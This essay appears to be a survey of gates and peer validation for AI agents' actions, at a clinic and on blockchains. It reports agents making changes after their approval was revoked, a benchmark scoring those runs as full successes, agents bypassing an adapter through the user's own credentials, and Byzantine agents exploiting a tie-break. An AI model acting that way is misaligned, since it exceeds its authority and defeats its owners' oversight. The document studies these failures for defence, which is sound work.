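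In the main behavioural study, five language models carried out 18 tasks that involved writing to a service. Their instructions permitted a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Midway, the owner withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. The agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool to check the status. No gate protected the service in the runs below, and the figures show how often the agent completed its task by making an unauthorised change.

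| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

(Claude Fable 5 has smaller totals because its provider's safety filter refused many of the requests.)

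The first column is partly unfair to the models, since in many cases nothing they could read would have revealed that the facts had changed. But in 14 cases per model the ordinary reading tools would have revealed it, and GPT-5.6 Sol still made the unauthorised change in eight and Gemma in 13. The stronger models almost always obeyed the rule when told that the facts had changed, but most did not reliably check for themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status tool after the change in 34 of 36 runs, Sonnet in 12 and Qwen in none. A notice can also arrive too late, and Qwen often sent its write before one could reach it.

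A standard test of agents' competence would not detect this. Santos-Grueiro ran three customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark and revoked the agent's permission just before its first change to the database. Four of the five models made the change anyway in every run, and the benchmark's official scorer gave them full credit because the database ended up as the customer had asked.

When CommitGate protected the service, no unauthorised change went through. Santos-Grueiro points out that this was true by construction, because the gate and the scorer applied the same rule. The failures of weaker checks are more informative. In one set of 300 runs, where approvals and tickets belonged to separate services, he compared CommitGate with an unguarded path and three partial checks. One partial check confirmed only that the ticket had not changed, so it let through a change whose approval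 the owner had already revoked. The other two read both services just before the write and caught that revocation, but only CommitGate also caught one that came between their check and the write.

The difference is that the final check and the write are atomic, so nothing can happen between them. If approvals are stored in a different service from the data, the approval service issues a single-use reservation for the exact action, with an expiry time. The data service uses up the reservation in the same step as the write. A small gap remains, because a reservation stays valid until it expires even if someone revokes the approval behind it. A clinic that wanted a patient's telephone call to revoke an approval immediately would need very short reservations or a way to cancel them.

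Agents mostly behaved well when they met a refusal. In coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet tried to publish a correction after someone had silently revoked permission for the production system. All 12 attempts succeeded without a check on the approval, and none succeeded with one. In 11 of the 12 runs with the check, the agent instead published to a test system, for which it had separate permission. The instructions had named that alternative, so the result is weak evidence of what an agent does when the only way forward is forbidden.

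CommitGate's check added little delay, on average between 0.17 and 0.63 milliseconds more than a simpler authoriser took to admit a request. Its strictness was a greater drawback. When 16 workers tried to change the same record at once, only one succeeded each time, because its write made the other 15 approvals out of date. In another test, changing a field that the agent had never read invalidated its approval. These are effectively false rejections, and a busy clinic that tied every approval to the whole patient record would have many of them.

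Santos-Grueiro's tasks were mostly synthetic, and a service that performed all the same checks did just as well as CommitGate. The results therefore support the five requirements more than the particular software. The approvals came from the data's owners, not a panel of peers. A panel would probably make the timing problem worse, because the facts would have more time to change while several agents deliberated.

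### Three ways to hold the gate

All these designs rely on a trusted component. In Guarded Commits, it is the adapter and the services around it, and Bindschaedler and colleagues say that anyone who controls one of them defeats the guarantee. The adapter must also be the only holder of the credential, but they note that coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands where the user's own credentials are accessible, so an agent could bypass the adapter.

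In Salas's test, when every action went through his central service, it issued 18 commands and the outside system recorded 18 effects. When some agents also had credentials to use the outside system directly, it recorded 26. The service's own ledger remained internally consistent but contained no record of the extra eight. Comparing the ledger with the outside system's records exposed all eight within about 130 milliseconds, after they had taken effect.

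The clinic could instead divide the power to approve among the peers by splitting a cryptographic key. The mail server would send patient records only with a valid signature, and no agent would hold the whole signing key. In a 3-of-5 scheme, any three of five holders can sign and any two cannot. The standard method, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, hides the key s in a quadratic:

f(x) = s + ax + bx²

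The arithmetic is modulo a large prime, a and b are random, and the five holders receive f(1) to f(5). Any three of these points determine the quadratic and therefore reveal s, whereas two are compatible with every possible s. Threshold signature schemes build on this to let three holders sign together without reassembling the key.

Suppose, as before, that each peer wrongly approves 10% of forbidden proposals and that the errors are independent. The chance that at least three of five peers approve a forbidden proposal is

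10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.9%

If an attacker controls two of the five peers, a forbidden proposal passes when at least one of the other three wrongly approves it, and the chance of that rises to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If two peers are offline, the other three must all approve. If each of them also wrongly rejects 10% of permitted proposals, about 27% of permitted proposals fail.

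The agent proposing an action should hold no share in its approval, or the threshold should count only the other agents' shares. If each of the clinic's five agents held one of the five shares, the billing agent would sign its own proposal and need only two of its four peers, which would raise the chance of an unsafe approval to about 5%.

A split key removes the need to trust one party with the decision, but the mail server must still be trusted to require the signature. This is less of a problem on a blockchain, where the signature itself moves the money. A signature on yesterday's proposal is also still mathematically valid today, so the signed message needs an expiry time and a single-use number, and somebody has to recheck the facts. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave approval by several parties out of their design.

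Replication avoids relying on a single executor, such as the mail server, by giving every node its own copy of the data. Each node checks a proposed change before updating its copy. If the billing agent tries to delete a patient's file, the honest nodes keep their copies, and only the nodes that accepted the deletion lose the file. This works for anything that exists only as these copies, such as an account balance on a shared ledger. It doesn't prevent disclosure, because any node with a copy of the forty files can send them to the insurer even if every other node refuses.

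Replication has its own problems. For cases where a central service cannot mediate everything, Salas tested three local gateways that admitted actions based on a replicated store. The system behaved correctly in normal conditions, but in one stress test a gateway that relied only on a faulty clock admitted an action about 26 milliseconds too early. In another, the store lost its majority. No unsafe action went through, but the system took 545 milliseconds to recover, missing its 500-millisecond deadline. Salas recommends a central service wherever every action can be forced through it, and local gateways only where that is impossible.

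### When refusal blocks and when it only delays

A peer's refusal may delay an action without stopping it. Suppose a system picks one approver at random in each round, a single approval is enough, and a share c of the approvers always refuse. Each round then has a 1 − c chance of approval, so the proposal takes 1/(1 − c) rounds on average and is blocked only if every approver always refuses (c = 1). If three of the clinic's four peers refuse to release the files and the billing agent can keep asking peers at random, it needs four attempts on average.

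If a proposal needs a quorum of k approvals from n agents, n − k + 1 agents that consistently refuse can block it permanently. Three refusals are enough in a 3-of-5 scheme, and one is enough if approval must be unanimous.

Consistency matters because language models can give different answers to the same question. With the error rates above, a forbidden proposal has a 0.9% chance of passing a 3-of-5 vote. If the peers judged it afresh each time, an agent that submitted it 50 times would have about a 35% chance of getting it through. Real errors probably vary less between attempts, but a gate should still record what the peers have refused and limit resubmission, because otherwise a quorum also only delays a forbidden action.

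The best-known test of the single-approver case comes from Ethereum, a blockchain on which one participant at a time proposes the next block of transactions. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. According to Ledger Insights, the sanctions followed allegations that criminals had used it to launder $7 billion, including at least $455 million stolen on behalf of North Korea. Many who assemble Ethereum's blocks then began leaving out transactions from the sanctioned addresses.

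By October more than half of all blocks appeared to exclude them, as Haig, in *'Sad Milestone in Censorship' Puts Pressure on Flashbots and MEV Players*, reported from data by the tracking site MEV Watch. The share later peaked at 79% and fell to roughly 70%, according to Blockworks. The Block's *Ethereum's OFAC-compliant blocks fall to 27%* records a much deeper fall after that. Ethereum produces a block about every 12 seconds, so the formula gives these expected waits for a sanctioned transaction:

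| Share of blocks that exclude it | Expected wait in blocks | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 1.4 | 16 seconds |
| 70% | 3.3 | 40 seconds |
| 79% | 4.8 | 57 seconds |
| 99% | 100 | 20 minutes |

If every block has the same chance of coming from a producer who refuses, then even at the peak, refusal by nearly four-fifths of block producers would have delayed the sender's transaction by about a minute. Blockworks drew a similar conclusion and did not count anything below about 99% as real censorship. The case is discouraging evidence about gates, because a large majority applied the rule and the transactions still went through.

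There were also fewer independent refusers than the percentages suggest. *Censorship Resistance and Compliance Behavior in the Ethereum Consensus Mechanism* describes how specialised builders assemble blocks and pass them to relays, which offer the most profitable ones to the proposer. The proposer signs a block before seeing its full contents. So although many proposers nominally chose the blocks, a few relays did much of the excluding. Flashbots was the largest relay at the time, and The Block reports that it began filtering in August 2022. Similarly, a quorum of many peers that all rely on one upstream filter would be less independent than its size suggests.

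Censorship on Ethereum could have gone from delaying sanctioned transactions to excluding them completely. Other participants, called validators, attest to each new block, and their attestations determine which version of the chain survives. Martin Köppelmann, a co-founder of the blockchain company Gnosis, pointed out in a post that Haig quotes that the censoring validators could stop attesting to blocks that contained the sanctioned transactions. If they had a majority, their own chain would eventually win, and it would not include those transactions. Validators who only leave a transaction out of their own blocks delay it, but whether they can exclude it depends on how many of them also reject other validators' blocks that contain it.

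Something close to this happened on Sui, a blockchain where a transaction needs signatures from validators that hold more than two-thirds of the voting power. In May 2025 a thief exploited a flaw in Cetus, an exchange that runs on Sui, and took about $223 million by the exchange's own estimate. Validators then began ignoring transactions from the thief's addresses, which froze about $162 million, because a little over a third of the voting power is enough to block a transaction. The thief had already moved the rest to another blockchain. Validators holding about 90% of the voting power later supported a software change that moved the frozen money without the thief's signature, so that Cetus could return it to users.

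The quorum stopped the transactions it refused, which Ethereum's block producers could not do. But it had not stopped the theft, because the thief's original transactions were valid under the rules the validators were checking, so the validators approved them. They could block further transfers of the stolen money only after people had recognised the theft.

### The objection that blocking is censorship

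Peers that can block a thief can also block anyone else. Tornado Cash, as Ledger Insights notes, served both criminals and legitimate users who wanted privacy, and the block producers refused both. The sanctions they were applying ended in 2025, after a US appeals court held in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024) that the Treasury had exceeded its powers by sanctioning the service's self-executing code. On Sui, the validators used a software change to move money out of a thief's account without the account holder's key. The same change would have worked equally well against a dissident or a business rival.

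Defenders of peer validation have to accept that peers can block actions, and argue that this power is tolerable, because a gate that can only delay actions would not have protected the forty files. This means they can't use the reply that delay isn't censorship, which Blockworks made about Ethereum. The New York Fed's researchers were also less comfortable with the Ethereum episode. According to Ledger Insights, they considered Ethereum's resistance to censorship tenuous because most participants had complied.

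A higher quorum limits the peers' power to act, since more of them must agree, but it also makes it easier for a few of them to block a proposal. If a 3-of-5 scheme becomes 4-of-5, two peers can block a proposal instead of three. A clinic that raised its quorum to protect patients' records might find that two faulty agents could hold up every pharmacy order.

A better reply is to separate the power to stop an action from the power to take a different one. On Sui, a little over a third of the voting power could freeze the money, but moving it required a vote and a change to the software. The clinic could likewise let two peers hold a transfer without letting them alter a record or send a message themselves. A hold could also expire, or go to a person for a decision, unless the objectors named the part of the shared rule that the proposal would break.

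The objection's importance also depends on who owns the system. The clinic's managers can already switch off any of their agents, so a gate gives them little new power. The patients and the insurer have more to fear, because a wrongful refusal would harm them and they have no vote. The objection is stronger still when the agents belong to several companies, because each company's agents could block a competitor's business and present this as a safety check.

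## Whether a peer can tell in advance that an action breaks the rule

Even if no agent can bypass the gate, peers can enforce a rule only when they can recognise a violation in a proposed action. Some rules are easy to check this way, but with others no single action breaks the rule, so even perfectly careful peers would have nothing to reject.

### What a veto can enforce

The basic result comes from Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). He considered a monitor that watches a program step by step and can only halt it when the next step would break a rule. Such a monitor can enforce a rule only if three things are true:

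1. The rule judges each run of the program by itself, without comparing it with other runs.
2. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can put it right.
3. A run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call a rule of this kind a safety property. In symbols, P is a safety property if, for every run σ,

¬P(σ) ⇒ σ has a finite beginning σ′ such that ¬P(τ) for every run τ that starts with σ′

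where ¬P(σ) means that σ breaks the rule. In other words, every breach happens at a definite point, and the monitor can stop the program just before it.

In one of Schneider's examples, a program may not send a message after it has read a file. Reading and sending are each harmless alone, and to enforce the rule the monitor needs to record only whether a read has happened. According to Basin et al. (2012), this class also includes access rules that depend on past events.

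A veto gives peers much the same power as Schneider's monitor. An agent whose action is refused can usually try something else instead of halting, but Schneider noted that this doesn't widen the set of enforceable rules. Peers may also have information that his monitor lacked, such as the proposer's plan, which could help them foresee a breach. He left open how much such information would add.

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) also lets the monitor suppress an action or insert one of its own. As in *Kairos*, the monitor can then hold actions back until they satisfy the rule, which lets it enforce some rules that are not safety properties. While it holds the actions, it reports to the program that they have taken effect. In one example, a program that does anything at all must eventually perform an audit, so the monitor holds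 every action until the audit happens.

This method fails when an action has to reach the outside world to work. If a monitor only simulates sending an email, it cannot observe how the program handles the reply, because no reply will come. It also cannot insert an action that needs a secret key it doesn't hold.

### Five rules at the clinic

The clinic might want its agents to follow all five of these rules, but the rules need very different things from the peers.

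| Rule | What a peer must see | Is a veto enough? |
|---|---|---|
| No record leaves without consent | The patients, the recipient and the current consent register | Yes |
| Total spending stays under a cap | All past payments and all approved ones | Yes, if the peers keep a common count |
| No group of patients is treated worse on average | Outcomes for comparable patients in every group | No |
| Urgent cases must be reported | Incoming cases, and whether a report went out | No, because someone has to make the report |
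| No set of harmless actions may add up to harm | Every agent's past actions, and which combinations do harm | Only if the peers can recognise the action that completes the set |

The consent rule is the easiest to check, because sending a record without consent is a definite event. It is harder to decide what counts as sending. Schneider pointed out that his rule about files works only if "send" is defined to cover every way the program can send a message, including obscure ones. At the clinic, that might include a calendar invitation with a diagnosis in its title.

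A slightly different rule, that the insurer learns nothing about a patient's health without consent, is much harder to check. Suppose the billing agent answers most queries within an hour but takes a day when the patient has a psychiatric diagnosis. It sends no records, but the insurer could learn what the delay means. Whether a delay reveals anything depends on how the agent would have handled other patients, so peers cannot tell from a single run. Schneider used the same reasoning to show that rules about information flow are not safety properties. The peers could enforce only a stricter rule, such as a fixed reply time for every query, which would also delay harmless replies.

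A payment that takes the total past the spending cap is also a definite event, but peers can't recognise it from the proposal alone. Suppose the cap is €10,000, the agents have spent €9,000, and two of them each propose to spend €800. Either payment is fine by itself, but together they would bring the total to €10,600. So the peers have to count approved payments that haven't gone out yet and agree on which proposal came first. The clinic could avoid this by giving each of its five agents a budget of €2,000, much as Minsky and Ungureanu's controllers did with database queries. But then the pharmacy agent couldn't place an order for €2,500 even if the others had spent nothing.

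A veto works worst for the rule about equal treatment. Suppose patients from two districts should wait equally long for an appointment on average. So far, 50 patients from the north have waited an average of 10 days, and 50 from the south an average of 14. The appointments agent now proposes an appointment for a southern patient after a 12-day wait. This would lower the southern average to 13.96 days, but the south would still be worse off. A veto would make this patient wait even longer. The peers could instead veto an early appointment for a northern patient, but that wouldn't give the slot to anyone in the south.

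An average can also recover, so an early gap doesn't yet break the rule. The clinic could turn the rule into a safety property by saying that the gap must never exceed five days, but averages over a few patients vary a lot. If the first northern patient waits three days and the first southern patient waits nine, the gate would block a fair scheduler. And if the rule concerns how the agent tends to treat each group, checking it means comparing many possible runs. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a rule that a program's cryptographic keys must be uniformly distributed across its runs. A monitor cannot enforce this because it observes only one run at a time. At the clinic, somebody would have to audit many decisions together and then change how the agent schedules.

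Grizard and colleagues' simulation showed that a gate can't make an agent act, and the reporting rule requires an action. Adding a deadline makes the rule a safety property, but the gate still can't enforce it. If the records agent must report an urgent test result within an hour, the breach happens when the hour ends, and, as Schneider observed, a monitor can stop a program but can't stop time. The peers can enforce something weaker. In another of Schneider's examples, a seller who has taken a payment may do nothing except deliver the service. Similarly, the peers could refuse all the records agent's other proposals until it reports the result. The agent could still do nothing, and its ordinary work would stop in the meantime. The gate could also send the report itself, but it would need to recognise urgent results and hold the credentials to send them, which would mean doing the job of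 the agent it was supposed to check.

The last rule addresses the problem that the combined result may be unacceptable even if every agent acts morally. Nallur and Collier (2019) also raise this problem in *Ethics by Agreement in Multi-agent Software Systems*. For example, the appointments agent gives a researcher a list of postcodes and visit dates, and the billing agent later gives the same researcher a list of ages, procedures and visit dates. Neither list names anyone, but together they may identify a patient. If the clinic can define the harmful combination, the rule is a safety property and the peers can veto the second list.

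To tell whether a disclosure would break the rule when combined with others, peers need a record of every agent's disclosures. The number of combinations grows quickly, and a thousand disclosures contain 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. The researcher may also have a list from another source, which no peer can see. Even when the veto works, it blocks whichever agent asks last, although that agent's request may be the more important one.

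### What a partial view costs

A central checker could keep all this information in one place, but in a hospital group with several hundred agents, a neighbour sees only a small part of the system. *Introduction to local certification* (Feuilloley, 2019) illustrates this limit with computers connected in a line, each of which can see only its direct neighbours. Joining the ends of the line forms a ring, in which every computer sees two neighbours, just as a computer in the middle of a line does. No local check can therefore accept every line and reject every ring.

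Agents could meet the same problem when they delegate authority. Suppose an agent may pass on an instruction if another agent has authorised it, and the chain of authorisations is meant to start with a doctor. If the chain loops back on itself, every agent can name the agent that authorised it, even though no doctor gave the instruction.

The remedy is to give each computer a certificate, a small piece of extra information that its neighbours can also read. In the line, the certificate is the computer's distance from one end. A computer with distance d checks that one neighbour has d − 1 and that the other, if there is one, has d + 1. Only a computer with a single neighbour may have distance 0. In a ring, no assignment of numbers passes these checks, because a computer with the smallest number has no neighbour with a smaller one and so raises an alarm. Similarly, each agent could carry the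 number of steps back to the doctor, with 0 reserved for an agent that holds the doctor's order. In a system of 300 agents, this number fits in nine bits.

Korman, Kutten and Peleg introduced a general model for such certificates in *Proof labeling schemes* (2005). *Complexity landscape for local certification* (2025) defines two requirements for them. Completeness means that if the property holds, some assignment of certificates makes every node accept. Soundness means that if the property does not hold, at least one node rejects, whatever the certificates. The nodes therefore don't have to trust whoever issues the certificates, so the proposing agent could supply them itself.

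The hospital group could check its spending cap by arranging its agents in a fixed tree and giving each agent a certificate that states the total spent by that agent and all the agents below it. Each agent adds its own spending to the totals of the agents directly below it and compares the result with its certificate. The agent at the top also compares its total with the cap. If every agent uses the right figure for its own spending, at least one check fails whenever the true total exceeds the cap. Feuilloley traces certificates to networks that use them to detect faults and then recover. A gate would instead have to check certificates for the state that a payment would produce, before anyone makes the payment.

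Soundness guarantees only that at least one peer will reject, which fits poorly with majority voting. With a quorum of three out of four, the three peers that noticed nothing could outvote the one that found the mistake. Every peer would need a veto, which brings back the drawbacks of a unanimous quorum.

Certificates can also require a lot of data and communication. *Local certification of local properties* (2023) notes that nodes with unique identifiers can certify any property, but that the certificates may be huge. The general method gives every node a map of the whole network. Korman and colleagues found that checking a result sometimes takes more communication than computing it. A certificate can show only that the facts held by different nodes are consistent, so it cannot reveal a withdrawal of consent that nobody recorded.

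Under some conditions, agents can enforce a joint rule without communicating. A shield is a program that checks a learning agent's actions and replaces unsafe ones with safe ones. A central shield checks the actions of all the agents jointly. In *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Melcer, Amato and Tripakis split a central shield into one shield per agent.

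For each situation, the algorithm starts with one combination of actions that the central shield allows. It then considers further actions, one agent at a time, and permits an action only if it is safe alongside everything the other agents may already do. It also excludes any action that would leave the separate shields unable to determine from their next observations which state the central shield would be in. The order matters when agents compete for the same space, because one gets right of way and the others have to work around it.

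In the main test, two agents had to swap places on a grid without colliding. Each had five possible moves, which gives 25 combinations. The central shield allowed an average of 23.30 of these and the split shields 22.07, so splitting the check ruled out few additional combinations. Agents with either kind of shield never collided in testing, whereas agents without shields collided about 12 times per 100 episodes on one of the maps. In a harder task, where the agents had momentum and could not observe each other's speed, unshielded agents starting from random positions committed about 116 violations per 100 episodes, while shielded agents committed none.

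These results depend on strong assumptions. Someone must first build a correct central shield, which requires an accurate model of how actions can change the situation. All the agents must also be able to work out the same description of the situation at every step. Melcer and colleagues wrote several versions of their model with subtle but serious bugs before getting it right. Their shield for the grid had 71,130 states before they removed the redundant ones. The size of a central shield tends to grow exponentially with the number of agents.

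The clinic does not fit these assumptions well. Its agents see different records, partly to protect patients' privacy, and nobody has an exact model of what an insurer will do with a file. The separate budgets for the spending cap, a simple version of the same idea, work because money is easy to model.

### Code or interpretation

Peers that have all the facts still have to apply the rule. If the clinic writes the rule as code, the same facts always produce the same verdict, and the staff can test the code before they rely on it. But the code doesn't account for context its author left out, which is partly why He and Yu's static policy approved about a third of unsafe requests. Nallur and Collier add that rules written in advance carry the designer's biases and work poorly in situations the designer didn't foresee.

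A language model can read what the consent form says. Suppose a patient wrote, "Send my insurer whatever they need for my knee operation," and her file also covers treatment for depression. Code that looks only for a signed form would approve sending the whole file, while a model would probably notice that she consented only to sharing what the insurer needs for the knee operation. However, the model might decide differently if it is asked again, or if the billing agent words the proposal differently. The clinic then no longer has a fixed rule in Schneider's sense, because the peers could allow a transfer once and block the same transfer another time.

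The model also reads text from parties with an interest in the outcome, so Li and colleagues' objection to rules in prompts applies to peers too. The billing agent might claim in its explanation, or the insurer in an email, that the form covers the patient's whole treatment. The clinic could show the peers only structured facts, but this would also remove much of the context that made a model useful.

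Combining code and models would probably work better than using either alone. Code could check the register, the recipient and the spending total, and its refusal would be final. Models would judge only the remaining questions, and they could add refusals but not overrule the code. Schneider showed that several monitors working together enforce all their rules at once, so a persuasive email could not get a proposal past the code. Like a larger quorum, this would cause more false rejections.

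A model could also read each consent form when the patient signs it and suggest a register entry for a member of staff to confirm. The gate could then apply that entry with code, and nothing the billing agent wrote later would change it. This suits consent, which a patient gives once and the clinic uses many times, but it wouldn't suit a rule such as "treat patients with dignity", where almost every proposal raises a new question.

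### Whose rule it is

Peers could do harm by perfectly applying a bad rule. Nallur and Collier would let the agents work out the rule themselves. They argue that people have never agreed on one set of ethics, that standards change, and that no designer can foresee every interaction between agents from different makers. They follow an account of human ethics in which norms such as sharing food lasted because people expected to meet again and could easily notice and punish anyone who didn't share.

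One proposal is a tournament in which agents play a series of different games. For example, they might play 100 rounds of the Minority Game, where agents win by choosing what most others do not, and then 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, where each player has an incentive to cheat a partner. Each agent can simulate the consequences of its actions, recognise agents from earlier games and propose rules that the others accept or reject. Agents that do well survive, and the rules most of them still follow at the end become the ethics of their society.

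Nallur and Collier describe this as work in progress and report no results. The main difficulty is that a rule can be stable among agents without being good for people, who are not players in the games. The clinic's agents might settle on never questioning each other's proposals, because this would save them all time. Nallur and Collier accept that agents might agree on a code that people find unacceptable, and suggest a formal grammar that rules out such codes. But somebody has to write the grammar, so the approach still depends on a designer. They also expect different codes to emerge and stronger negotiators to have more influence, whereas peer validation needs one rule for everyone. Their suggestion that developers could use the process before deployment is more promising, because people could inspect the resulting rules and adopt only those they accept.

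Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, put the responsibility on the people who build the system. They write about agents that run on blockchains and similar networks and may have no identifiable owner, or no owner who can switch them off. They argue that rules for these agents must be part of the protocol, the technical procedure that determines which actions can take effect. A gate is such a rule. Because an agent cannot disobey a gate, Hu and Rong set four conditions on its use: legitimacy, contestability, transparency and non-domination.

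Legitimacy means the rule has proper authorisation. The clinic has an owner and, in most countries, privacy law behind its rule, but a network of agents from many companies may have neither. Voting is an imperfect substitute. Hu and Rong note that in blockchain organisations wealthier members tend to have more votes, few members take part, and people without tokens have no say. A vote among the agents could be worse, because a company could win it by running more agents.

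The second condition, contestability, requires a way to challenge and change the rule. Hu and Rong's suggestions include upgrade procedures and expiry dates. But anything that makes rules easier to correct also makes them easier to weaken. A manager in a hurry could amend the consent rule instead of obtaining the missing consent. A waiting period before amendments take effect would make this harder, but would also keep a harmful rule in force for longer.

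For transparency, Hu and Rong want a plain-language account of a protocol's values, constraints and trade-offs as well as its code. Publishing these details can help people evade the rule. For example, if the peers are known to examine only payments above €1,000, an agent can split a larger payment into smaller ones. And when language models interpret the rule, a patient can't tell from its published text how the models will read it. The clinic would need to publish past verdicts too, without revealing anything about the patients in them.

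Non-domination means nobody can use control of the protocol to exercise arbitrary power over others. This is probably the hardest condition to meet, since somebody has to write and maintain the gate. Hu and Rong warn that protocol designers and standards bodies could gain power without being accountable for it. Giving several peers a vote does not necessarily spread this power. If all four of the clinic's peers run on one company's model, that company could change how they read the consent rule with a single update.

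Hu and Rong acknowledge that existing proposals meet only some of these conditions. The clinic is better placed than the networks they describe, because a patient who objects to its rule can complain to a manager, a regulator or a court.

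## Whether the peers can reach a joint verdict when some are faulty

Faulty peers are a fairly simple problem when one trusted gate counts the votes. Each peer sends a single signed vote to the gate, so a faulty peer cannot tell different peers different things. Suppose the gate requires k approvals from n peers, f of which are faulty. If k is greater than f, the faulty peers cannot approve an action by themselves. If k is at most n − f, they cannot block every action by staying silent. The clinic's quorum of three out of four meets both conditions for one faulty peer.

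The problem is harder when no single component counts the votes. A hospital group might run a separate gate at each of its sites, so that one failure doesn't stop all work. Two gates could then reach different verdicts on the same transfer, or each approve a payment when the two payments together exceed the spending cap. The gates have to agree even though some may send false messages. Computer scientists call this Byzantine agreement, after *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) by Lamport, Shostak and Pease.

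### Three agents and one liar

Suppose the records agent looks up a patient in the consent register and reports "consent" or "no consent" to the appointments agent and the pharmacy agent. One of the three may be a Byzantine node, and nobody knows which. The honest agents must end up with the same answer. If the records agent is honest, that answer must be the one it reported. The two recipients therefore tell each other what they heard, but this doesn't help:

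1. Suppose the records agent is honest and reports "consent" to both. The pharmacy agent lies and claims that it heard "no consent". The appointments agent must accept "consent", because the records agent is honest.
2. Now suppose the records agent is the liar. It reports "consent" to the appointments agent and "no consent" to the pharmacy agent, which truthfully passes this on. The appointments agent has received exactly the same messages as before, so it again accepts "consent".
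3. By the same reasoning, the pharmacy agent accepts "no consent", since for all it knows the appointments agent is the liar. The two honest agents now disagree.

Adding a fourth agent solves the problem. Each of the three recipients gets one report directly and two passed on by the other recipients, then takes the majority. If the records agent is honest, at most one of these reports is false, so the majority is right. If the records agent is the liar, all three recipients are honest and compare the same three reports, so they find the same majority.

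N nodes can tolerate f liars only if N is at least 3f + 1. If six agents could tolerate two liars, for instance, three agents could each play the part of two of them and tolerate one liar, which is impossible. The clinic's five agents can therefore tolerate one liar, and it would need seven to tolerate two. Exact agreement also takes at least f + 1 rounds of messages, according to *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026). The paper explains the 3f + 1 bound as giving the honest agents a strict majority, but 2f + 1 agents would be enough for that, and three agents with one liar still fail despite their honest majority.

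The result changes if agents sign their reports. The pharmacy agent then cannot forge a report from the records agent, and if the records agent signs two conflicting reports, they prove that it lied. Lamport and colleagues showed that, with signatures, the honest agents can agree despite any number of liars, provided every message arrives within a known time.

Without such a time limit, the bound of 3f + 1 returns, because a silent node may be faulty or just slow. A node can then safely wait for only N − f votes. Any two sets of N − f voters share at least N − 2f members, and at least one of these must be honest, or the two sets could certify opposite verdicts. So N − 2f must be greater than f, which means N must be at least 3f + 1. The clinic's quorum of three out of four is the smallest example. Any two sets of three peers share two members, at most one of which is faulty, and an honest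 peer signs only one verdict.

### Agreement on the wrong verdict

Byzantine agreement ensures that honest nodes reach the same decision, but that decision may be wrong. Xu and Ounis (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, found an example in their own protocol. Ten agents, two of them Byzantine, judged whether the evidence supported a claim, refuted it or was insufficient. A verdict needed signatures from five agents (2f + 1, with f = 2).

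On one claim about climate change, five of the eight honest agents voted "insufficient" and three voted "support". The two Byzantine agents also voted "support", which tied the vote at five to five. The protocol resolved ties in favour of "support", as its published rules specified, and issued a valid certificate for the verdict that most honest agents had rejected. Every node agreed on the result and every signature was genuine. Without the tie-break, the attackers would have needed three agents to outvote the honest majority.

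Requiring a clear lead is a better remedy than treating every tie as a refusal, because two liars could then use ties to block proposals. If there are f liars and the leading verdict is ahead by more than f votes, it is still ahead after their votes are removed, so it must have been the most common verdict among the honest agents. However, the group decides fewer cases under this rule. On Xu and Ounis's 50 claims, the original protocol reached a verdict 90% of the time. Requiring a lead of one vote reduced this to 88% and stopped the attack they had found. Requiring a lead of three, which is necessary for a guarantee against two liars, reduced it to 72%, or 64% when the liars could read the honest votes before casting their own.

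A clear lead guarantees only that the verdict matches what most honest agents thought. If most of the clinic's honest peers misread the same consent form, a verdict with a clear lead will repeat their mistake.

Xu and Ounis also tried to certify the agents' reasons. Two of the clinic's peers might both approve a transfer, one because it found a signed consent form and the other because it mistook the insurer for a hospital. Their protocol converts each explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning, and accepts a group of explanations only if the embeddings lie close together.

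Comparing embeddings of the explanations worked badly when agents wrote freely, because honest explanations varied more than the attacks differed from them. The protocol's limit was an angle of 0.65 radians. In a small pilot, the attacks kept the honest verdict and cited real evidence but corrupted the reasoning. The typical attack lay between 0.58 and 0.85 radians from the common centre of the honest explanations, while a tenth of the honest explanations lay more than 0.99 radians from it. In a larger comparison with 200 attacks, the embeddings caught at most 8% of them at a false-alarm rate of 5%. A much simpler check of the wording caught between 38% and 80%.

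Xu and Ounis found, on only eight tasks, that a stricter output format made honest explanations about twenty times less varied and the attacks no less distinct. The clinic might therefore ask its peers to fill in a short form naming the patient, the recipient and the clause of consent, and compare the entries. But comparing reasons would not help the peers decide more cases, because Xu and Ounis proved that their protocol commits in exactly the same cases as a certified vote count with the same guarantee of a correct verdict.

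### A test that every node can repeat

The usual definition of Byzantine agreement says that if all honest nodes start with the same value, they must decide on that value. If they start with different values, many versions of the definition allow them to decide on anything, including a liar's suggestion. Cachin, Kursawe, Petzold and Shoup (2001), in *Secure and Efficient Asynchronous Broadcast Protocols*, closed this gap with a condition called external validity. All nodes have the same test Q, and

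an honest node decides on v ⇒ Q(v) is true.

The value v usually includes its own proof, such as a signature, so that every peer applies Q to the same information. At the clinic, v could contain the list of forty files, the insurer's name and a signed extract from the consent register. Q would check the signature and confirm that every patient on the list has consented to this recipient. A Byzantine peer could still propose a transfer that lacks consent, but the honest peers could not adopt it. Agreement therefore guarantees compliance to the extent that Q captures the rule.

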